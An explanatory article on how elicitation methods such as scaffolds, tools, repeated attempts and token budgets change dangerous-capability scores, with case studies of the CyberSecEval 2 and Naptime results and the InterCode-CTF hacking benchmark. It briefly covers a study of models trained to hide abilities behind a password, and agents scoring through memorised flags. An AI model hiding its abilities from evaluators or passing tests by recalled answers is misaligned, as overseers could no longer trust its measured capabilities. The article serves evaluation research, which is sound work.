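# How better elicitation changes dangerous-capability scores and their comparison with earlier results

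## What a dangerous-capability score depends on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm if a person misuses the model or it acts without supervision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomous work. The tests resemble exams or practical exercises. In biology, a model may have to explain why an experiment failed. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a contained hacking exercise in which the model shows it has broken in by finding a hidden string of text.

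A dangerous-capability score measures a model together with everything the testers did to help it, although it is often reported as a percentage of tasks solved, which looks like a measurement of the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, argues that a capability claim with no account of the testing conditions is really a claim about one test configuration. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models in its sample disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The sample covers fields such as medicine and law, so that figure may not hold for safety testing, but the argument about testing conditions still applies.

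### From a score to a decision

Developers test their own models before release. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests developers' models and studies testing methods. Developers also bring in specialists. OpenAI used SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

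The score matters because developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. METR (2024) gives an example protocol for comparing a model with these thresholds. The evaluator runs the model on the tasks, combines the results into one number, adjusts that number for what more testing effort or further training might add, and compares the adjusted number with the thresholds. METR's number is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The 2024 version was rougher and balanced failures on shorter tasks against successes on longer ones. METR proposed one hour as a deliberately conservative cut-off. A model with a measured horizon below that seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold scale-up.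 The safety margin is the claimed distance between measured ability and a threshold, so an error in measuring ability causes an equal error in the margin.

OpenAI's practice leaves more to judgement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' scores. Astra passed three, and OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level for models that could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. In hacking, OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert trials against hardened software and placed Astra at "Critical", the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

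### The parts of a protocol

Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's ability, including prompts, tools, agent software, fine-tuning, repeated attempts and computing budget. A protocol is the full set of test conditions, including elicitation, the tasks and the scoring rule. These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

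A language model by itself only produces text. The **scaffold** is the program around it that lets it act in steps, call tools and see the results. For example, if the model mistypes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the error message, and the model can then correct the mistake. **Tools** are what the scaffold can call, such as a Python interpreter, which lets a model that is bad at long multiplication do the calculation in code. Extra scaffolding does not always help. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports another team's component-by-component test, in which tools added 3.3 percentage points, middleware 2.2 and long-term memory 5.6, while the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own.

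Testers can also give the model several attempts at each task. **Pass@k** is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the score for a single try. If a model has a 20% chance of success on every task, five independent attempts give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it instead always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 20%. Readers therefore need the results for each task to convert a published pass@1 into a pass@5.

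Using pass@k also means assuming that someone can identify the correct attempt. This is easy in a CTF, where finding the hidden string confirms success, but may be impossible without an expert for a biology question. Reported metrics vary accordingly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' disclosures and shows that a single developer reported pass@12 for CTFs, often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks, and "consensus@32", the most common of 32 answers, for multiple-choice biology.

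The **token budget** is the most text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model may read and write on one attempt. It limits inference compute, the computing power used to work on a task rather than to train the model. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a proof scores zero. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, from the customary one million tokens to ten million. The average score of six models rose by 11.7 points, though the test had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a budget far larger than the customary one added 0.3 points.

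**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, often on a small set of examples. Testers use it to remove refusals, for instance, because a model that declines to discuss viruses may still be able to answer questions about them. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tested ways to elicit those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering the model's internal activations was ineffective.

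**Reasoning training** goes further by teaching a model to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Given a hard equation, the model tries one method, finds that the result fails a check, and starts again. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the company produces this behaviour with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) on chains of thought.

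### Why a score is a lower bound

A legitimate success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. METR (2024), in guidelines for testers, separates "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove, from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. A failure is real if the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept and there is no obvious fix. Spurious failures are the clearest form of under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that leaves ability it already has unmeasured. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this neatly.

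*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe performance, which can fall short of competence. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that longer runs, more fine-tuning and different scaffolds could bring out more.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how far above the lower bound a model's true score can be. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, with a very large number of refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the same answers scored 90.00%, which is above the threshold. The true figure presumably lies between the two, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.

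A score can be read as a lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. METR notes that testers can also overestimate capability by wrongly classing real failures as spurious and correcting them.

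Second, the bound holds only for people who can match the test conditions. A model that solves 60% of tasks with a good scaffold and ten attempts may solve far fewer for a novice using a chat window, so a tester has to decide which users the test should represent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to extrapolate its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers liked the principle and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed.

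The score therefore sets a minimum for safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that safeguards must cover at least the abilities testers have demonstrated, and must go further by an unknown amount because nobody can test every prompt and tool that users might try.

### Two models and two protocols

A lower bound is awkward enough for one model. Comparing two of them is worse, because testing methods improve while models do. Suppose testers examined an old model under the protocol of its day, and a new model under a better one. There are four possible scores, and the numbers here are invented:

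| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

Published reports usually give only the 20% and 70% scores, so readers will tend to attribute the whole 50-point rise to the new model.

How much of it belongs to the model? Hold the old protocol fixed and the new model adds 30 − 20 = 10 points, which leaves 40 for the protocol. Hold the new protocol fixed and it adds 70 − 35 = 35, which leaves 15. Both sums are correct. They differ because the better protocol helps the new model by 40 points and the old one by only 15. That difference is the interaction between model and protocol:

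(70 − 35) − (30 − 20) = 25 points.

The rise therefore consists of 10 points from the new model under the old conditions, 15 from the new protocol applied to the old model, and 25 that appear only when the two are combined. Splitting the 25 evenly would give 22.5 points to the model and 27.5 to the protocol, but the even split is a convention that no experiment would confirm.

The two missing scores need different experiments. Testing the new model under the old protocol, called a bridge run, gives the 30%, and re-running the old model under the new protocol gives the 35%. Either experiment allows a fair comparison of the models under the same conditions, but measuring the interaction between model and protocol requires both. The 10 points are the rise that testers would have reported had they kept the old protocol. The 35 points are the new model's advantage for somebody with current tools,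 which is usually what matters for risk. If a capability threshold were set at 33%, the new model would fall below it under the old protocol, even though the old model would exceed it under the new one.

Real data for all four cells are scarce. McFadyen and colleagues remark that evaluators seldom use comparable set-ups across model generations. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test that it introduced with Astra, OpenAI does give pass@4 for both Astra (99.2%) and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol (68.7%), so that comparison uses one protocol. Even when researchers try to isolate the effect of the protocol, the model may change too. Gringras and Salahshoor offer an illustrative estimate that a weaker scaffold keeps only 53% of a model's performance, but they acknowledge that the model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

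The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest to measuring an interaction between model and protocol. It ran three successive models from each of two developers with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally continued to improve. A larger budget therefore widened the gap between generations, as in the invented table. Splitting a fixed budget across ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse than with a single long attempt. With six models, this evidence is suggestive at best. It does mean that better elicitation can bias the comparison in either direction, because an old score may understate the old model by more or by less than the same protocol would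 understate a new one, depending on which part of the protocol has improved.

### Whether a reasoning model is a new model

All of this assumes that one can tell a new model from a new protocol, which reasoning training makes harder. A developer takes an old base model, which has learned only to continue text, and trains it at length with reinforcement learning. The resulting model has different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but may have little new factual knowledge.

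There is a decent case for calling reasoning training elicitation. METR's guidelines already treat fine-tuning for basic agency as part of a proper test, and reasoning training is similar but more extensive. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 after its initial training raised scores on a set of agent tasks by 26 points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But large-scale reinforcement learning may also teach a model new abilities, and outside testers cannot apply it without access to the model's weights. The 26-point gain does not settle the question, because scores would rise whether the training drew out existing abilities or added new ones.

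If the new model in the table is the old base model plus reasoning training, its share of the 50-point rise depends on whether that training counts as elicitation or as making a new model. If it counts as elicitation, there is only one underlying model, the share is zero, and the original 20% was the result of severe under-elicitation. If it makes a new model, the share is 10 or 35 points, as before. The choice also changes what "re-running the old model" means. If the training makes a new model, re-running means loading the old weights into a current scaffold, which gives the 35%. If the training is elicitation, re-running means training the old base model again with current methods, which costs much more and would likely produce something close to the model that already scored 70%.

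For most comparisons, the second view is more useful. A large training run makes a new model, but a setting that controls how long the model may reason, with its weights unchanged, is part of the protocol, like any other budget. Light fine-tuning to remove refusals is also part of the protocol, though there is no sharp line between light and heavy fine-tuning. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that better scaffolds or post-training could make such a model much more dangerous years after release, and suggests that developers repeat their evaluations as these methods improve. For these models, the repeated evaluations have to include any training an attacker could plausibly add.

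## CyberSecEval 2: the same tests with tools added

In the first half of 2024, Meta and Google each tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same set of small hacking exercises. Meta's researchers reported an average score of 0.05 out of 1. Two months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws in software, reported 1.00. Project Zero published enough detail to explain most of the difference.

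### How Meta ran the tests

The exercises come from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. In each exercise, a model gets a short program with a deliberate flaw and must find an input that triggers the flaw. A generator writes most of the programs at random, so that models can't have memorised the answers. It also produces a working solution for each program, which guarantees that the exercise is solvable.

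Two categories concern memory errors. In the buffer-overflow tests, a program can be made to write more data into a region of memory than it can hold, so the excess spills into neighbouring data. A model earns 0.5 for causing the spill and 1.0 if the spilled data also meets a stated condition. The second category, which Project Zero calls "advanced memory corruption", covers a wider range of bugs and scores each answer 1 or 0.

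Under Meta's conditions, the model received the source code and had to reply with one string in a fixed format, without any accompanying reasoning. It could not run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times but averaged the results, which made the estimate steadier without giving the model extra chances.

Under these conditions, most models scored zero on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected scores to rise with general coding ability. They also wrote that if models could solve such exercises reliably, it would indicate a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities.

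### What Project Naptime changed

Project Naptime is a scaffold for finding software vulnerabilities, which Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023 and described in June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024) objected that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. A human researcher tries a hypothesis and uses the result to try again, and a test that doesn't allow this could miss a real advance in ability.

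Naptime follows five principles:

- The model has space to reason at length.
- It can interact with the program and correct near misses.
- It has specialised tools.
- Software checks every proposed solution automatically.
- The model makes several independent attempts, because models proved inefficient at exploring several hypotheses within one attempt.

The model could use a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger (which pauses a running program so that its state can be inspected) and a reporting tool for submitting a solution to be checked or giving up. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, so twenty attempts allowed up to 320 steps, whereas Meta had allowed one reply.

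### Which models stand behind the headline scores

Project Zero reported that scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption. Each rise is the difference between the best score any model achieved in Meta's paper and the best score any model achieved under Naptime.

Both buffer-overflow scores belong to GPT-4 Turbo, but the two memory-corruption scores come from different models. Meta's per-model results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, show that the 0.24 came from Mistral Small. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 and reached 0.76 with Naptime, so its own improvement was larger than the headline rise. Nobody knows what Mistral Small would have scored with tools, because Glazunov and Brand could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with Mistral's models.

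They also ran Meta's original prompt themselves before adding anything. This matters because a commercial model can change while keeping its name. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Test conditions | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Advanced memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt re-run, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
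| Meta's prompt with a crash detector, one attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with the crash detector for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The re-run matched Meta's figure on memory corruption and scored 0.03 lower on buffer overflows. Naptime's claimed improvement of "up to 20x" would be fiftyfold if measured from Project Zero's own score of 0.02, so the multiple means very little when the starting score is this close to zero.

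### How much came from tools and how much from attempts

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the Naptime set-up. A single attempt with Naptime raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71, while 20 attempts under Meta's prompt raised it to 0.20. When Project Zero combined the two, the score reached 1.00, which is 0.11 more than the separate gains would give.

Even this overstates what repeated attempts achieve. Every success under Meta's prompt earned only half marks, so a score of 0.20 means that GPT-4 Turbo got halfway on about 40% of the exercises and finished none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with more attempts of this kind. With Naptime, ten attempts were enough for a perfect score.

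The 0.69 reflects several changes at once, because Naptime let the model reason, run the program and use tools. Project Zero reported no run in which the model could reason freely but had no tools. Some of the gain may have come just from letting the model work through the problem before answering.

On the memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 after Project Zero added a crash detector. A memory error doesn't always crash a program, so a correct answer can go unrecorded, and the detector makes such errors easier to catch. The model's task had not changed, so this part of the rise reflects better scoring more than better elicitation.

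From 0.32, Naptime with one attempt added only 0.04, and 20 attempts without Naptime added 0.10. Together they added 0.44:

(0.76 − 0.36) − (0.42 − 0.32) = 0.30.

Half of the rise from 0.16 to 0.76 therefore depended on having both tools and several attempts. That fits Project Zero's reason for using several attempts, since a model with tools can test a different idea each time. Under Meta's prompt, extra attempts soon stopped helping.

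Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some of the generated programs contained an unintended shortcut, which let a model cause a crash without finding the planted flaw. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and the highest score of any model was 0.58, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The improvement is still large, but 0.76 overstates how well the models did on the intended problem. Others still quote 0.76. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a paper on a different hacking benchmark, repeats both headline rises and attributes them to agent design, without mentioning the crash detector, the repeated attempts or the shortcut.

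The scores with Naptime were not the models' limits either. On the version that still had the shortcut, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Project Zero doubled the number of steps to 32. The team had not searched extensively for the best settings, because a high benchmark score was not its main goal.

### What the old prompt hid about newer models

Project Zero's results also let us compare two models under two protocols. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. With Naptime and the same number of attempts, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. The newer model's lead grew from 0.01 to 0.79, so someone who had used only Meta's prompt would have seen almost no progress from one generation to the next.

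Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit fully from Naptime. It has to request the source code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and smaller models often fail at one of these steps. On memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with a single Naptime attempt (0.26) than with Meta's prompt and the crash detector (0.28).

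Part of the gap, however, arose because neither Meta's prompt nor Project Zero's initial one said that the buffer-overflow exercises required the model to exploit a vulnerability. When Project Zero added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Project Zero expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report testing this. The 0.79 lead is probably too large, because the better protocol still under-elicited the weaker model.

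### The 71% and 100% in later arguments

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart use this case as evidence that testing cannot establish an upper limit on ability. They write that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, but with Naptime it exploited 71% after one attempt and 100% after several. All three numbers match Project Zero's results and refer to the same model, which makes this a fairer comparison than the headline rise on memory corruption.

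Their wording does present an average score as a share of vulnerabilities exploited. The test awards half marks, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that the model fully solved one exercise in twenty. If Meta's runs were like Project Zero's re-run, GPT-4 Turbo fully solved none. The "single attempt" behind the 71% also allowed up to 16 steps with a debugger, which gave the model much more opportunity than the single reply behind the 5%.

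These details don't weaken the point about upper limits, but they limit how far the example generalises, because on memory corruption the same model reached only 0.36 after one attempt with Naptime, and most of that improvement came from the crash detector.

### What a perfect score was worth

By Meta's stated standard, reliable success on such exercises would have signalled a breakthrough. Project Zero had just achieved that success in one category but did not claim a breakthrough. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools still needed "substantial progress" before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

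Their reason was that the exercises leave out much of a security researcher's job. Every benchmark program contains a bug, and the model always reaches it in the same way. In real software, a researcher first has to work out where to look and how much of the system an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the exercises to targeted fuzzing, in which a researcher uses software to feed a program many inputs until something breaks.

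In mid-2024 Meta and Project Zero held similar views of what models could do in practice, but only Project Zero's view was well supported. Meta had inferred from low scores that models were weak, and those scores rose as soon as the test conditions improved. Project Zero based its argument on what the exercises fail to measure, so it holds even for a model that scores 1.00.

Naptime soon developed into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that in early October the system had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and that SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. According to SecurityWeek, 150 processor-hours of fuzzing had failed to find the same flaw. The team called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do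 at least as well. The discovery shows that an agent developed from Naptime could sometimes find exploitable flaws in real software, but one case can't show how often it would succeed.

### Whether Meta revised the tests

Meta published the next version of its suite in July 2024, about a month after Naptime. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used it to test Meta's Llama 3 models, keeping the same kind of exploitation exercises and again giving the models no tools. They acknowledged that the Naptime results showed tools and scaffolding could improve performance, and said they planned to explore this in future work.

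The conclusion hardly changed. The largest Llama 3 model beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%, which Wan and colleagues described as incremental progress, not a breakthrough. The comparison covers more than memory errors, but it uses the kind of prompt that had given GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo equal scores on buffer overflows. Wan and colleagues also argued that finding real vulnerabilities takes several steps of reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, which current models could not do. GPT-4 Turbo had already done something similar with Naptime, but only on small programs.

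Meta added a test in which models act in steps. Llama 3 could issue commands from one machine to attack another, and every attempt at exploitation failed in 85 runs. Wan and colleagues noted that they had not tried advanced prompting and that a skilled user with a better scaffold might succeed. They still judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low because the model's measured abilities were so limited. Not testing a better scaffold was a serious gap because Meta was releasing the model's weights to the public.

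Meta's documentation for CyberSecEval 4, the following version, still describes the exploitation tests as capture-the-flag challenges, and the main addition is a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, still includes the original exploitation test in its *CyberSecEval_2*, and the example commands run it on GPT-5 nano, a much later model. Testers could use Meta's old prompt for a bridge run and obtain a score comparable with those of 2024. On buffer overflows, though, the old protocol barely distinguished GPT-4 Turbo from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

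## InterCode-CTF: from 29% to 95% in 2024

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. In December, Palisade Research reported 95% with a simple agent and argued that earlier studies had failed to draw out what models could do. But Palisade changed the model and the list of tasks as well as the elicitation, so better elicitation may not explain the whole 66-point rise.

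### The exercises and the early scores

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that lets a model write code, run it and react to the output. Its 100 CTF tasks come from picoCTF, a hacking competition and practice site for high-school students. For each task, the model gets a short instruction and some files, such as an image or a program, on an isolated Linux machine where it can type commands. It succeeds by submitting the hidden flag. Most of the tasks test general computer skills, code-breaking, or working out what a program does. Only six come from the categories on exploiting programs and websites.

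GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang et al., 2023) concluded that language agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not perform multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

DeepMind then included the exercises in a wider set of dangerous-capability evaluations (Phuong et al., 2024), and Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. According to Palisade's paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, DeepMind took this as a sign that the model had little ability to exploit systems. DeepMind also noticed that its agents often came up with the right action but did not rank it first. This hinted at under-elicitation, because a model that ranks the right action second may well choose it on another attempt.

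In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 out of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent that could use interactive programs such as a debugger. Palisade's result followed in December.

| Result | Model | Scaffold and tools | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang et al., 2023 | GPT-4 | Basic command loop, 10 turns | 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | – | – | 24 of 81 (29%) |
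| EnIGMA, September 2024 | – | Agent with interactive tools | 1 | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Palisade's baseline | GPT-4o | Basic command loop, 10 turns | 1 | 26 of 85 (30%) |
| Palisade's best agent | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Reasoning before each command, 30 turns, extra security software | 5 | 81 of 85 (95%) |

Dashes mark conditions missing from Palisade's comparison, which gives only totals for earlier work. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA as using no repeated sampling, which is the basis for the single attempt shown here.

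### Which tasks counted

Palisade dropped 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. Dropping them was reasonable, but it raises the percentages. When Palisade re-ran GPT-4 with the basic loop, the model solved 40 tasks, the same number as in 2023, which is 40% of the original 100 tasks but 47% of the remaining 85.

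Other teams use different subsets of the tasks. Wei and colleagues kept 90, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) kept 91. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* has 78. DeepMind's total of 81 doesn't match Palisade's list of the tasks DeepMind excluded, which also leaves 78.

The difference in task lists can't explain the gap between DeepMind's and Palisade's scores. DeepMind excluded the tasks Palisade excluded and seven more, leaving 78. Palisade's agent failed four tasks on its own list, so it would have solved at least 74 of DeepMind's 78, which is still 95%.

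The choice of tasks matters more for EnIGMA. If it solved none of the fifteen tasks that Palisade dropped, its 72 successes would be 85% of Palisade's set, and Palisade's lead could be as small as 10 or 11 points. Palisade's agent also had five attempts at each task, while EnIGMA had one.

### What changed in Palisade's agent

The basic loop showed the model only its last five commands and their results, cut each result to 500 characters, and stopped after ten turns. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it.

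Palisade let the model see its whole history and raised the limit on each result to 3,500 characters. It installed packages that the model had tried to use, and ran everything on Kali Linux, a system built for security testing. It turned on Structured Output, an OpenAI feature that makes a model reply in a fixed format. The main change to the prompt was the use of ReAct, an existing method in which the model writes a thought before each command.

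The best agent also used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to write a plan before turn 12. GPT-4o did the rest of the work.

Palisade's ablations, in which it changed one part of this agent at a time, gave these results:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |
| Original command parsing, no structured output | 73 |
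| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 |
| No extra packages | 78 |
| 10-second limit on each command, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |

The reasoning model made little difference. Without the planning step, GPT-4o alone still solved 78 of the 85 tasks in five attempts. With the basic loop, it had solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten. Nine extra attempts therefore added 17 tasks, and the better agent solved another 35 with half as many attempts. This comparison is the best evidence for Palisade's claim because the model and tasks were the same.

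GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o, solved 71 tasks in the good scaffold, far more than GPT-4o solved in the poor one. However, GPT-4o-mini had a plan from o1-preview to follow.

The ablations give weaker evidence about which improvement mattered most. Apart from changing the model, removing structured output lowered the score most, because it had helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags in the right form. Failures to do either are spurious in METR's sense, because a small fix removes them. Differences of two to four tasks may be due to chance, since Palisade had seen agents solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with identical settings. Near a perfect score, extra attempts can also make up for a missing tool, so removing one part at a time understates each part's contribution.

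None of the ablations removed ReAct or reduced the number of attempts. Palisade calls ReAct its most significant improvement, but bases this on comparisons of whole agent designs. Its first ReAct agent used GPT-4o alone for ten turns and reached 83%, or about 71 tasks. Palisade doesn't make clear how many attempts that took. If it took one, the plain agent and EnIGMA performed about equally well.

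The score may also reflect overfitting. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks by reading logs from the same tasks it used for the reported score, and it held no tasks back for a final test.

### Tests with one model

Later work more cleanly separates the effect of the model from that of the protocol. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 Turbo on all 100 tasks with one attempt each. It solved 39 in InterCode's original environment and 73 with their agent, CTFAgent. The model, tasks and number of attempts were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the gain.

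CTFAgent adds a better working environment, with stronger tools, live connections to servers and hints about common mistakes. It also looks up relevant passages in a database built from published solutions to past competitions. The environment alone brought the score to 59 and the database alone to 61. The 59 is the safer figure, because the database might contain solutions to the test problems. Even so, Ji and colleagues wrote the hints after watching models fail, and they allowed up to 30 rounds of interaction.

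They also found that many failures in the original logs had little to do with hacking. Agents wrote scripts that needed Python packages missing from the test machine, such as *gmpy2*, and then could not install them.

Wei and colleagues studied how much an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which had a pass@1 of 58%, and set aside 36 InterCode-CTF tasks for testing. With less than $36 of computing, they raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Repeated attempts helped, with diminishing returns, but having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure worked better. A pass@k score from plain repetition can therefore understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

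A score that allows repeated attempts can also overstate what an attacker could do. Repeated attempts require a target that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own machine. A real login page may lock the account after a few failures. For that kind of attack, Wei and colleagues use pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

### Leaked solutions

Solutions to old competition problems are available online, so a model may have seen them in training. Palisade began to suspect this when an agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. In another case, an agent used a web address from a different task.

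To test for leakage, Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them in only one or two turns, which Palisade read as a sign that the tasks were easy. Removing all nine would leave the best agent with at least 72 of 76, which is still 95%.

That check catches a memorised flag but could miss a memorised method. An agent that remembers a published solution can follow its steps to the flag and receive the same score as one that solved the task itself. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects more generally that checking the flag does not show how the agent found it. Palisade concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, but considered neither its own evidence nor EnIGMA's conclusive.

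Leakage is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's rise from 26 tasks to 78, because the model had memorized the same material throughout, although a better scaffold may have given it more chances to use that material. Leakage is a more serious problem when comparing different companies' models. Palisade suggests that leaked tasks may explain why GPT models initially scored higher than Gemini on this benchmark.

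Better agents evidently help on newer problems, which models are less likely to have seen. In picoCTF's 2024 competition, CTFAgent placed in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, while an earlier agent framework placed in the top 47.2%. *CTFusion* (2026) compared agents on a different public benchmark and in live competitions, where solutions could not yet have leaked. Even the weakest pairing of model and agent solved 10.56% of the public tasks, but the three models tested averaged 5% to 7% in live competitions. Leakage or harder problems could explain the drop.

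### How far Palisade's claim holds

Palisade wrote that earlier studies "did not access the full extent of models' capabilities". The evidence for this is strong for OpenAI's models. With ten attempts and no other change, GPT-4 improved from 40 to 53 of the 85 tasks, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo improved by much more with better scaffolds.

For DeepMind's 29%, the claim is only plausible, because Palisade tested no Gemini models. GPT-4o scored 30% with the basic loop, so without better elicitation a newer model would not necessarily have beaten Gemini 1.0. But we can't infer how much Gemini 1.0 would have gained from Palisade's agent, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on buffer overflows, while GPT-4o-mini did very well on InterCode-CTF. DeepMind remarked that its agents ranked some correct actions too low, which suggests that its score was an underestimate. Measuring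 by how much would require running Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's agent.

### DeepMind's later tests

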